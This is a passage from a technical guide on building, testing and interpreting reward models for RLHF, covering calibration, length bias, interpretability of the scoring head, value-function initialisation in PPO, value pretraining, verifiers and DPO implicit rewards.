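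After training, a developer can set the bias so that demonstrations have an average score of zero, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Suppose four demonstrations score 2.1, 1.4, 3.0 and 1.5. Their mean is 2.0, so the developer subtracts 2.0 from the bias. A policy response that scored 2.6 now scores 0.6, one that scored 1.2 now scores −0.8, and the difference between them is still 1.4. It is easy to add the mean by mistake, which would raise the demonstrations' average to 4.0.

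After centring, a positive score means "better than the average demonstration", and a fixed penalty, such as −1 for an unfinished response, has a more predictable effect. GRPO doesn't need centring, because a constant shift in the scores cancels within each group of responses.

Yuan and colleagues also rescaled their scores for GRPO. They subtracted the median of the validation scores, divided by a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect, and applied the logistic function to get a reward between 0 and 1. With a median of 2 and a spread of 1.5, scores of 2, 5 and 8 become 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Unlike centring, this changes the differences between responses' scores. Going from 2 to 5 raises the reward almost four times as much as going from 5 to 8, which reduces the gain from pushing a score to an extreme.

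### Accuracy by data source

The first acceptance test is pairwise accuracy on held-out preferences, measured separately for each source. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* reports that identical training settings gave 70.2% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, 76.2% on UltraFeedback and 92.3% on a dataset from Argilla, so a score of 75% would be strong on the dialogues but poor on Argilla's data. An overall figure would depend mostly on how many pairs each source supplied.

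Accuracy can vary as much within one dataset. Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model, with one billion parameters, averaged 62.8% on summaries, but its accuracy on individual batches of labels ranged from 50.8%, about chance, to 77.1%.

They also broke accuracy down by labellers' confidence rating, and were surprised that the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best on the "lowest" ratings. It scored 79.5% at a rating of 1, 58.9% at 4, 58.1% at 6 and 76.5% at 9. No pair in their results has a rating of 5. This pattern suggests that the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary at 1 to a strong preference for the other at 9, with doubtful cases in the middle, in which case the model would have done best on the clearest pairs.

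The held-out data should include labellers and prompts that are absent from training. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and held-out sets. They also divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four at a time, and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new labellers and 72.4% for those in the training groups, so most of what the reward models learned carried over to other labellers from the same programme.

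Accuracy measured on a small subset has a wide margin of error. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 200 independent pairs and 1 point with 2,000. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, so the margin is wider than for the same number of independent pairs.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the gap between two responses' scores correctly predicts the probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred, which is 73% for a gap of 1 point and 88% for a gap of 2. To test this, a developer sorts held-out pairs by gap, divides them into groups and compares the accuracy in each group with σ(gap).

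Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the gap but did not follow this curve closely. They call their models under-calibrated and suggest that the variety of the validation data is the cause. A model that is well calibrated on some sources can still look poorly calibrated when the curve combines sources with very different accuracy, so the results of this test should also be reported for each source.

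If a model is consistently overconfident, the developer can divide all its scores by a constant. Suppose the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time when the two scores differ by 2. A 73% win rate corresponds to a difference of 1, so dividing the scores by 2 corrects the overconfidence. In practice, the developer would choose the constant that gives the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Dividing by 2 does not change any ranking, but in PPO it has the same effect as doubling the coefficient β of the KL penalty.

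### Seeds, repeated scores and length

Two reward models with equal accuracy can rank different pairs correctly. Two models with 69% accuracy would agree on 38% of pairs if they never made the same mistake, 57% if their mistakes were independent, and 100% if their mistakes were identical. A developer should therefore train at least three models with different seeds and measure how often they agree. Pairs on which they disagree are good candidates for more labels.

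Huang and colleagues found that the overall accuracy of their reward models varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points, although the standard deviation reached 3.1 points on single batches of labels. They also measured how often the models agreed with GPT-3.5. The two larger sizes agreed with it on 72.6% and 76.7% of pairs, but the one-billion-parameter models agreed on only about 40%. Reversing every ranking would improve a rate that far below 50%, so a developer who saw it should check for swapped labels or a scoring fault before concluding that the model is too small.

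Next, the developer repeats the padding check described earlier, scoring a few fixed texts individually and in a batch, and then scores them individually again. If the two individual runs give different scores, dropout is usually still active. Dropout randomly sets some values inside the network to zero during training. Huang and colleagues turn it off for reward models, as does Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI).

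To test for a bias towards length, a developer can split held-out pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response. Suppose people preferred the longer one in 58% of pairs. A reward model that is right on 85% of those pairs and 52% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 71%, but it does barely better than chance when the shorter response is the preferred one. The developer can also add a sentence that repeats something the response has already said and check that the score does not rise.

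### Benchmarks and the policy's own responses

A public benchmark shows how a reward model compares with others. RewardBench 2 is a reasonable general choice, but its ranking can be misleading for a specialized task. In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested several widely used reward models on cultural appropriateness by having them pick the best of 16 responses. On NormCompass, their own test of 222 scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the selected responses from 1 to 5.

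| Reward model | Parameters | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP | 4B | 3.92 | 60.23 |
| CRISP | 0.6B | 3.87 | 58.89 |
| INF-ORM | 70B | 3.83 | 55.44 |
| QRM | 27B | 3.80 | 56.23 |
| Skywork Reward, Gemma 2 | 27B | 3.79 | 56.01 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 3.75 | 54.45 |
| Skywork Reward V2, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 3.69 | 55.63 |
| Random choice | | 3.60 | 56.93 |

The two CRISP models scored highest on both tests. They have an advantage on NormCompass because the automatic evaluator that scores it also supplied their training labels, but this does not explain their lead on CultureForest. Every general reward model did worse on CultureForest than choosing at random, and each did worse when choosing from 16 responses than from eight.

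Reinforcement learning made the problem far worse. A 4-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model lowered the CultureForest score by 1.6 points when it picked from 16 responses. When Yuan and colleagues used the same model to train Qwen3-4B with GRPO, the policy's CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0, although its NormCompass score rose from 3.27 to 3.52. Training with the CRISP model raised both scores. A reward model that selects slightly worse than chance on a relevant test is therefore a poor candidate for reinforcement learning, even if results improve on another test.

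The last test before deployment should use responses from the developer's own policy. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that higher preference accuracy does not necessarily improve best-of-N selection. Retraining the reward model on verified outputs from the policy improved its choice of image captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

### Inspecting the head's direction

Acceptance tests show which responses a reward model scores higher, but only on the examples a developer thought to include. Looking inside the network can suggest more examples to test. The software library *reward-lens* uses the head's weight vector w to do this.

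In a transformer, each attention or feed-forward part adds its output to a running total for the token. The score is a dot product with w, so it also splits into a sum:

r = w · (embedding) + w · (output of part 1) + w · (output of part 2) + … + b

The library treats the final normalization layer as part of w. It can then calculate how much each model component contributes to the score, or apply w to the running total after any layer to show how the score changes from layer to layer.

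Suhail Nadaf, who wrote the library, applied it to about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench. In a Skywork reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B, the score difference between the two responses reached half its final size after about 90% of the 32 layers. In ArmoRM, it reached half after 64% to 78% of the layers, with more variation between pairs. The last feed-forward part was among the ten largest contributors to the difference in at least 96% of pairs in the main categories.

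A large contribution does not prove that a part caused the preference. To test this, Nadaf swapped one part's internal values between the preferred and the rejected response and measured how the score changed. On one Skywork pair, the last feed-forward part contributed 5.6 points, more than any other, but swapping its values had almost no effect. Swapping the values of the first feed-forward part changed the score by 30.3 points. Across all parts, the rank correlation between contribution and causal effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These figures come from a single pair in each of three categories. A full set of swaps took about 30 minutes per pair on an A100 GPU, while calculating the contributions took 10 seconds.

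The library can also compare w with concept directions, which it finds from the hidden states of contrasting texts. In the Skywork model, the cosine similarity with w was 0.34 for agreement, 0.32 for verbosity, 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so positive values for both suggest that the directions share something more general, such as fluent writing. Adding each direction to the hidden state raised the score in proportion to its cosine similarity, at a ratio of about 2.9 for every concept tested. This proportionality would be expected from simple geometry, so it adds little independent evidence that the reward model responds to the concepts themselves.

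The direct tests for bias used only one to three pairs each, and some of the results contradict the concept directions. On three pairs, the Skywork model penalized longer responses, although its verbosity direction pointed towards higher scores. On two pairs, it strongly penalized flattery, although the agreement direction had the highest similarity with w. A developer can use such findings to choose which biases to test next, using at least a few hundred pairs for each.

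### Features inside a preference model

For a more detailed view, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable in the text. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes an autoencoder with 32,000 features for each of six layers in a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model). The model used GPT-J as its body and was trained on data from HH-RLHF. The researchers estimated which features affected the score most, then removed them one at a time to measure their actual effect.

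Several of the strongest features were superficial. The model gave lower scores to text with web addresses, and separate features responded to parts such as "https" and ".com". Another feature responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did adding a reply in which the assistant said that it was wrong and the user was right.

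Some of these habits probably came from the training data. A reader of the study found 940 pairs in HH-RLHF where only the rejected response contained a web address and 199 where only the preferred response did. A model that always penalized web addresses would be right on 83% of those pairs. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, so there was much less reason to penalize that phrase.

The features explained only part of the score differences. Removing the ones for web addresses, repetition or apologies narrowed the score gaps between test responses but did not close them. The study examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, and its test prompts were under 100 tokens long. The autoencoders also worked poorly on later layers. The latest layer studied was layer 20 of GPT-J's 28. If most of the score difference appears as late in GPT-J as it does in the Skywork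 model, the study missed the layers where this happens.

A commenter asked whether reading high-scoring responses would have revealed the same patterns, but the study did not compare the two approaches. A developer can test for these patterns with little effort by adding thanks, an apology or a relevant web address to several hundred responses and checking how the scores change.

### Symptoms and likely causes

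For both training and evaluation data, Ai2's training program records accuracy, loss, the average scores of chosen and rejected responses, and the gap between those averages. Together with the acceptance tests, these figures can narrow down the cause of most faults.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss stays at exactly 0.693 | Both responses in each pair get the same score | The token where the program reads the score, and whether truncation removed the responses |
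| Training loss falls but validation loss rises | Too many epochs, or shuffled pairs from the same rankings | An earlier saved version, and grouping by prompt |
| The gap keeps widening but validation accuracy stays flat | Overconfidence | The calibration curve |
| Chosen and rejected scores drift together | Usually harmless, since the zero point is arbitrary | Centre the scores after training |
| The demonstrations' average doubles after centring | The program added the mean instead of subtracting it | The sign of the bias |
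| Accuracy is well below 50% | Swapped labels, or many ties counted as errors | A few pairs by hand, and the number of identical scores |
| Accuracy collapses after reloading | The saved file lacks the trained head | Scores of fixed texts before and after saving |
| Accuracy is near 50% on one source only | Noisy labels, unfamiliar content or a different chat template | Agreement between labellers, and the token indices |
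| A score changes when the text joins a batch | A padding fault | The attention mask, position numbers and scoring token |
| Two runs on the same text give clearly different scores | Active dropout | Whether the model is in evaluation mode |
| Accuracy is high only where people preferred the longer response | A length bias | More pairs with a better short response |
| Seeds have similar accuracy but rank many pairs differently | Too few comparisons, or noisy labels | Agreement after training on more data |
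| Good benchmark results but poor best-of-N choices | The benchmark's responses differ from the policy's | New comparisons of the policy's own responses |

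## Reusing the reward model as the value function

PPO uses two networks, each with a scalar head. The reward model scores a finished response, and the value function predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Developers often create the value function by copying the trained reward model, including its head.

The two networks then start with identical weights. During training, the reward model stays frozen and scores each response once, at the EOS token, while the value function outputs a value at every token and continues to be trained.

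The value function has to keep learning because the right prediction depends on how the policy will finish the response. For example, if the policy completes "The capital is" with "Lyon" half the time, the expected score is mediocre. Once the policy has learned to write "Paris", the prediction for the same three words should be higher. The quality of a given finished answer doesn't change as the policy learns, so the reward model can stay fixed.

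### Why PPO needs a prediction at every token

PPO adjusts the probability of each token separately, but the reward model gives only one score for the whole response. Because a score is meaningful only relative to others, PPO also needs an estimate of the score the policy usually gets on the same prompt.

The value function supplies the expected result. Lambert describes it as a learned baseline, which replaces the simpler averages the older REINFORCE algorithm subtracts from rewards. Subtracting a baseline makes the policy's gradient less noisy without biasing it, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

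*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the algorithm as a loop:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses.
2. The program adds up the rewards from each token to the end of its response.
3. It compares these sums with the value function's predictions to get an advantage for each token.
4. It updates the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
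5. It updates the value function to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

The reward r_t at token t is that token's share of the KL penalty, and the reward at EOS also includes the reward model's score. If T is the position of EOS, the return is

G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T.

This is the regression target for the value function, whose loss at each token is ½(V_t − G_t)². The advantage in its simplest form is

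A_t = G_t − V_t.

V_t is the prediction just before the policy chooses token t, so the program reads it at the position before token t. For the first token of the response, that position is the last token of the prompt. The program doesn't need a prediction at EOS, because no reward comes afterwards.

Suppose the policy answers the question about France with "It is Paris", which is four tokens including EOS, and the reward model scores the answer 2.0. The policy assigns "It" and "Paris" higher probabilities than the SFT checkpoint does, so each of those two tokens receives a penalty of 0.1.

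| Token | Reward | Return | Prediction | Return − prediction | One-step error | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.72 |
| is | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.76 |
| Paris | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| EOS | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The simplest advantage gives the first three tokens the same 0.8, although the outlook improved only when the policy wrote "Paris". The one-step error identifies that token. It is

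δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

with a prediction of 0 after EOS. For "Paris", that is −0.1 + 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.7. The drawback is that this figure relies on the prediction of 1.9 being right.

Most PPO programs use a compromise called generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step error, and setting it to 1 gives the return minus the prediction. Stiennon et al. and Huang et al. both used 0.95. The last column of the table shows the result for the example.

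The scalar head can supply all these predictions in a single run, because the causal mask ensures that each output depends only on the text so far. With the GPT-2 reward model from the earlier code, and with `inputs` holding the tokenized prompt and response, the following lines make the copy and read the predictions:

```python
import copy

value_model = copy.deepcopy(model)
hidden = value_model.base_model(**inputs).last_hidden_state
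outputs = value_model.score(hidden)[0, :, 0]
values = outputs[prompt_length - 1 : -1]
```

Before any training, the last entry of `outputs` equals the reward model's score. The slice in the final line drops that entry, so the value function starts with outputs from the positions that the reward model's loss ignored.

### Why OpenAI copied the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues started their value functions from the reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT.

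A value function copied from the reward model has two benefits over a language model with a new random head. Its scores are already on the right scale, at least for finished responses, and its body already separates the features that the reward model scores highly. A random head gives the policy meaningless advantage estimates until the head has had some training. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that copying improves the policy's first gradients and reduces its drift during training.

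There is little direct evidence for copying the reward model into the value function. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a framework for simulating human feedback, reports that initializing the value function from the reward model worked much better than initializing it from the SFT model in preliminary experiments. It gives no figures, and the measure was the reward model's own score, which can rise while real quality falls.

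### The copied network before and after training

At the start of PPO, the copy produces the same values as the reward model. In the Reddit summary shown earlier, these were almost all negative before EOS, although the summary's final score was 0.65. Huang and colleagues write that after training, the value function in effect works as a per-token reward model, because it has learned to predict the return from every position.

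Their settings give a rough idea of how long this takes. They clip the value loss, so moving a prediction more than 0.2 from its value when the policy generated the batch doesn't reduce the loss further. At the token "GF", the copied network's output was −4.99. Moving it to 0.65 in steps of 0.2 would take about 28 batches, or 1.4% of the 1,953 batches in their full run. The actual number may be lower, since training on other tokens also moves this prediction.

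Nikulkov reports a similar figure from his PPO runs, where a value function copied from a standard reward model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. During those steps, the policy trains on poor advantage estimates. PPO evidently works despite this for summaries and ordinary chat answers, since InstructGPT and the reproduction by Huang and colleagues both improved their policies.

### Initialization bias in long responses

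Copying the reward model can fail badly when responses are long. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at ByteDance used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition maths, where the model writes a long chain of thought (CoT) before its answer. The model's responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and its accuracy fell.

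A program checked the final answers and gave 1 for a correct one and −1 for a wrong one. It ignored the chain of thought, so the reward did not favor writing less. The team therefore looked at the advantages and found that they were more positively biased for earlier tokens.

They traced this to the copied value function. The reward model had learned to score text only at EOS, and it tended to give lower scores to earlier, less complete text. Its predictions therefore rise simply because the response gets longer, and each rise looks like an improvement caused by the latest token.

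This can shorten responses. For example, suppose an 80-token response has a final score of 0 and no KL penalty. If the predictions were accurate, they would all be 0, and so would every advantage. If they instead rise steadily from −4 to just below 0, every one-step error is 0.05. With λ = 0.95, the first token then gets an advantage of 0.98 and the last one gets 0.05.

Suppose the policy sometimes stops after 40 tokens and also scores 0. The prediction at that point is −2, so choosing EOS has an advantage of 2, while continuing with the longer response has an advantage of only 0.87. The update therefore favours stopping, even though both choices lead to the same score. With λ = 1, both would have an advantage of 2, and the update would favour neither.

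Yuan, Yue and colleagues argue that the policy gradient can use any value function without becoming biased. This is true when λ = 1, because the prediction is then only a baseline. With a smaller λ, predictions for later tokens remain part of the advantage, so their errors still affect the policy.

The same team found a second problem in how the value function is trained. PPO programs often use GAE for the regression target too, which gives the final score less weight at each earlier token. With λ = 0.95, its weight 100 tokens before the end is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The target then consists almost entirely of the value function's own predictions, which may be wrong. Huang and colleagues trained on summaries of at most 53 tokens, where the weight at the first token is still at least about 0.07.

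### Value pretraining

The remedy for initialization bias is to train the value function before the policy changes. Yuan, Yue and colleagues call this value pretraining and do it in three steps:

1. Keep the SFT policy fixed, sample responses from it, and train the value function on their full returns (λ = 1).
2. Continue until the value loss is low and the predictions account for much of the variation in returns.
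3. Save the value function and load it at the start of every later PPO run.

For the second problem, they use λ = 1 for the value function's targets throughout PPO and a smaller λ for the policy's advantages. They call the combination value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO reached 5.6% accuracy, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With about 16,000 tokens, GRPO reached 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. The VC-PPO paper's introduction reports an improvement over plain PPO from 5.6% to 49.0%, but this appears to compare an 8,000-token run with a 16,000-token one. VC-PPO's advantage over GRPO did not extend to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GRPO scored 49.4% and VC-PPO 48.8%.

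Accuracy after 100 steps of PPO varied with the amount of value pretraining. It was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. The team thinks the network first adjusts to the range of the rewards and then learns which tokens improve the outcome. They suspect that pretraining beyond 100 steps overfits.

VC-PPO's published results do not include a run that leaves out only value pretraining. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan et al., 2025), published a month later by much of the same team, includes such a run, though it also adds several other changes to PPO. The table gives AIME 2024 scores in percent for the same base model. The PPO and VAPO scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem.

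| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO with GAE targets for the value function | 33 |
| VAPO with a fixed λ for the policy | 45 |
| GRPO, as DeepSeek reported | 47 |
| DAPO, a later method without a value function | 50 |
| VAPO without an extra loss on correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO | 60 |

Removing value pretraining lowered the score by 49 points, more than removing any other part. Value pretraining took 50 steps in the full method. Three complete runs all peaked at 60 or 61, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

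The fixed-λ row uses the same λ for responses of all lengths, while the full method sets λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l) for a response of l tokens. This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000, so training on longer responses depends more on the actual reward and less on predictions.

These experiments are a harsher test of copying than the usual training on preferences. Their rewards came from an answer checker, but the value function was copied from a reward model that had learned something else, so even an accurate copy would have started on the wrong scale. When PPO uses the copied reward model's own scores as rewards, the value function starts with the right outputs at least at the end of a response.

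In that more common setting, pretraining the value function may not help. Nikulkov tried freezing the policy for 25 steps while training the value function, and this did significantly worse than ordinary PPO. The freeze may have been too short, or unnecessary because the responses were shorter.

To check for the bias before starting PPO, a developer can sample a few hundred responses from the SFT policy and plot the copied network's average prediction and the average return at each position. If the predictions start far below the returns and rise towards the end, value pretraining is worth trying, especially for responses of thousands of tokens.

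### A shared body or a separate network

The value function can share the policy's transformer instead of having its own. The developer adds a scalar head alongside the unembedding layer, and both take the same hidden states as input. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a benchmark for reinforcement learning over several turns of conversation, does this with a linear head.

The shared design adds only a scalar head, while a separate value function adds a whole network with its gradients and optimizer state. These made up most of the extra memory in the earlier calculation for InstructGPT.

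The disadvantage of sharing a body between the policy and the value function is that the policy loss and the value loss update the same weights. While the new value head is still inaccurate, its large errors change the body that generates the text, so the developer has to choose a coefficient that keeps the value loss from outweighing the policy loss. The shared design also can't initialize the value function from the reward model, because a head trained on the reward model's hidden states doesn't fit those of the policy.

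Stiennon and colleagues compared the two designs on summarization, and the separate network reached clearly higher reward. In their main runs, the separate value function was initialized from the reward model. If it was in this comparison too, the higher reward comes partly from the better initialization and partly from the separation. They measured reward, not human preference, and published the result only as a graph.

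*LMRL Gym* reports that PPO training was sometimes unstable, mainly on a maze task, with performance rising for a while and then collapsing. It reports no known cause, so the instability is not clear evidence against a shared body.

Another way to save memory is to use the reward model, which is already loaded, as the value function. Nikulkov trained reward models with the lookahead and smoothness terms described earlier, which make their outputs at every token predict the final score. These terms have the same form as the two standard ways to train a value function. The lookahead term corresponds to regression on the full return, and the smoothness term corresponds to regression on the next prediction.

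He then tried three ways to use such a model in PPO: as the starting point for a separate value function, as a frozen network that serves as both reward model and value function, and as a frozen reward model with a trainable LoRA adapter for the value predictions. Compared with standard PPO, the frozen network used 27% less peak GPU memory and took 19% less time per step, with similar reward on validation prompts. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was also 26% lower.

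The LoRA version produced a policy about as good as the standard one. A language model judge preferred it in 33.7% of comparisons and the standard policy in 34.3%. The remaining comparisons were ties or had results that depended on the order of the responses.

A frozen value function can become outdated, because its predictions are based on how responses continued in the reward model's training data. It also wasn't trained to predict KL penalties. Nikulkov saw no loss of quality in his runs, but the predictions could become less accurate if the policy changes more. The adapter can keep learning and still needs far less memory than a second full network.

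### Training without a value function

GRPO doesn't use a value function, so it doesn't need to initialize one. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. GRPO subtracts their average, 1.0, to get advantages of 1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, then divides these by the standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so in "It is Paris", GRPO would reinforce "It" as strongly as "Paris".

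This is a crude way to assign credit, but it avoids initialization bias. According to *VAPO*, GRPO and similar methods are widely used for long reasoning because the group average stays reliable where a value function is hard to train. *VAPO* argues for value functions because they can identify which step went wrong, give less noisy advantages, and generalize from one response to others.

The AIME results support both sides. VAPO scored 10 points higher than DAPO, but its lead fell to 4 points without an extra loss on correct answers, which is unrelated to the value function. With a fixed λ, VAPO scored 5 points lower than DAPO. A value function can therefore improve on a group average, but only if the developer gets several details right. *VAPO* also mentions an earlier project, ORZ, which kept the value function but only matched the performance of GRPO and DAPO.

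By 2026, whether developers copied the reward model to initialize a value function depended on the algorithm. Developers who train on maths or code with GRPO and an answer checker need neither model. Those who use GRPO for qualities that a program can't check still need a reward model, as in the CRISP project of September 2026.

PPO remained in use alongside GRPO. In April 2026, Nikulkov called PPO the most common algorithm for training with learned reward models, although he gave no figures. PPO can learn from a single response per prompt, whereas GRPO needs several to compute an average. This is an advantage when each response takes a lot of time or compute to produce, such as when it involves a long series of tool calls.

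## Reward models that keep the language-model head

A reward model can keep the unembedding layer and derive its score from the language model's usual outputs, so the same network can still write text. The score can come from the logit of a single token, the probability of the whole response, or a verdict that the model gives after writing an assessment.

### A score from one token's logit

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, read the score from a single token. Their paper introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems, and a verifier for it, which is a reward model that predicts whether a solution is correct. They built the verifier from GPT-3 models in three steps:

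1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the 7,500 training problems for two epochs.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem from it, and label each one by whether it reaches the right answer.
3. Train the verifier on these 750,000 or so solutions for one epoch.

For each test problem, they sampled 100 new solutions and kept the one with the highest score.

The verifier keeps its unembedding layer and reserves one special token in the vocabulary for the score. If u_s is that token's row in the unembedding matrix, its logit is u_s · h, and the verifier's prediction is

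r = a (u_s · h) + c

where the gain a and the bias c are the only new parameters. This is a linear scalar head with the weight vector w = a u_s.

The gain and bias let the model use the same unembedding matrix for both the score and the text. Pretraining pushes down the logit of a token that never occurs, because any probability it gets is taken from tokens that do occur. Suppose the special token's logit is −20 after a wrong solution and −18 after a right one. With a gain of a = 0.5 and a bias of c = 10, the predictions are 0 and 1. The token's probability stays negligible, so the model can still generate text normally.

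The verifier's loss is the squared error of its prediction plus the ordinary next-token loss on text. Adding the text loss improved the verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a model that better understands how solutions are written can tell them apart more easily. GRM later got a similar benefit with a separate scalar head, so the result supports adding the text loss, not reading the score from a token.

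By default, the verifier makes a prediction at every token of the solution. A version that made one prediction at the end learned faster but soon overfitted, and the token-by-token version overtook it. Training with 20% dropout brought the single-prediction version to about the same level. GPT-3 had been pretrained without dropout, so the team first had to continue pretraining with it. A verifier that only ranks finished solutions can use dropout in training and switch it off for scoring, so this result is consistent with the advice to turn dropout off for PPO.

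With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once. With few training problems, the verifier didn't help. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions sampled per problem up to 400 and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. With 100 solutions per problem, taking a vote among the three to five that the verifier ranked highest worked better than using only the top one.

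### The scalar head already in the unembedding layer

An ordinary word can do the job of the special token. The developer adds a question after the response, such as "Is this answer correct?", and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The softmax function divides both by the same sum over the vocabulary, which cancels in their ratio:

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = u_yes · h − u_no · h = (u_yes − u_no) · h

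The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are therefore exactly the output of a linear scalar head with w = u_yes − u_no. Every language model with these two tokens contains such a head before any reward training. (If the unembedding layer has biases, their difference adds a constant.)

These log-odds also fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the model judges two responses separately and gives them probabilities p_1 and p_2 of being correct. If the judgements are independent and exactly one response is correct, the probability that it is the first one is

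p_1(1 − p_2) / [p_1(1 − p_2) + p_2(1 − p_1)]

which equals σ of the difference between the two log-odds. With p_1 = 0.9 and p_2 = 0.6, the log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, and the first response is the correct one with a probability of 86%.

The probability of "yes" is a less useful score when the model is confident. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, while their log-odds differ by 2.3. The ranking also changes slightly if the model spreads its answer over variants such as "Yes" and "yes", because the probability of one token then depends on how the model divides probability among them.

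This equivalence suggests a better way to initialize a scalar head. Instead of drawing w at random, a developer can copy the difference between the two rows. With the GPT-2 reward model from the earlier code:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

lm = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, dtype=torch.float32)
rows = lm.get_output_embeddings().weight
yes = tokenizer.encode(" yes")[0]
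no = tokenizer.encode(" no")[0]

with torch.no_grad():
    model.score.weight[0] = rows[yes] - rows[no]
```

The input then has to end with the question instead of an EOS token, because the hidden state at EOS need not encode a judgment of the response, and the copied direction would mean little there. Before any training, the score reflects the language model's own answer to the question, so this head, unlike a random one, starts with the accuracy of those answers. Its first gradients also push the body along a direction already related to correctness, which should reduce the early distortion that a random head can cause. GPT-2 is too weak for its answers to help much, but a recent chat model may start well above chance.

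The advantage should shrink during training, because the Bradley–Terry loss can change both the body and the head to fit the preference data. Lian and colleagues compared the two designs after training them as reward models for generated video. For physical plausibility and deformed subjects, the logit of "yes" reached 75.4% accuracy on familiar videos and 78.5% on videos from other generators, within one percentage point of the linear layer on the last token. For matching the prompt, both designs' scores collapsed to a few values.

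A developer who keeps the "yes" token could train the model as a classifier, with a target of "yes" for good responses and "no" for bad ones. Lian and colleagues tested a loss of this kind on their own attention head. Using it alone lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 76.0%. Adding it to their version of the Bradley–Terry loss left accuracy almost unchanged at 78.3%, but a video generator trained against the combined model scored lower on two measures of quality. They think the classification loss squeezes scores into two clusters and hides small differences between good videos. The average gap between good and bad videos also narrowed, from 3.72 to 2.97 points, but this can't explain the lower quality by itself. Their training algorithm, a form of GRPO, divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so shrinking every gap in proportion would have no effect.

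### Rewards from the probability of the whole response

An implicit reward model has no verdict token. Its score compares the probability that two language models give the response:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the model under training and π_ref is a frozen reference, usually the checkpoint from which training started. The policy that maximises the penalised reward assigns each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) e^(r/β). Solving for r gives the expression above plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so developers leave it out. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, so every model trained with DPO is also a reward model.

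Take the question about the capital of France, with β = 0.1. The reference gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.01. Assume that both models treat the EOS token alike. The rewards are then

0.1 × log(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.04 for "Paris", and

0.1 × log(0.01 / 0.1) = −0.23 for "Lyon".

The difference of 0.27 corresponds to only a 57% predicted probability that "Paris" is preferred, although the model now assigns it 90 times the probability of "Lyon". A scalar head could produce the same difference with a tiny change in the direction of a hidden state.

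Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained DPO models with the same data, data order, learning rate and batch size as their standard reward models, and set β to 0.05 to match their PPO runs. The standard models reached validation accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% at the three model sizes. The DPO models' implicit reward was less accurate at every size, across four random seeds, though the team reported its accuracy only in a graph. A learning rate chosen separately for DPO might have narrowed the gap.

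They suspect three causes:

- The standard loss applies only at the EOS token, while the DPO loss involves every token.
- DPO has the extra coefficient β.
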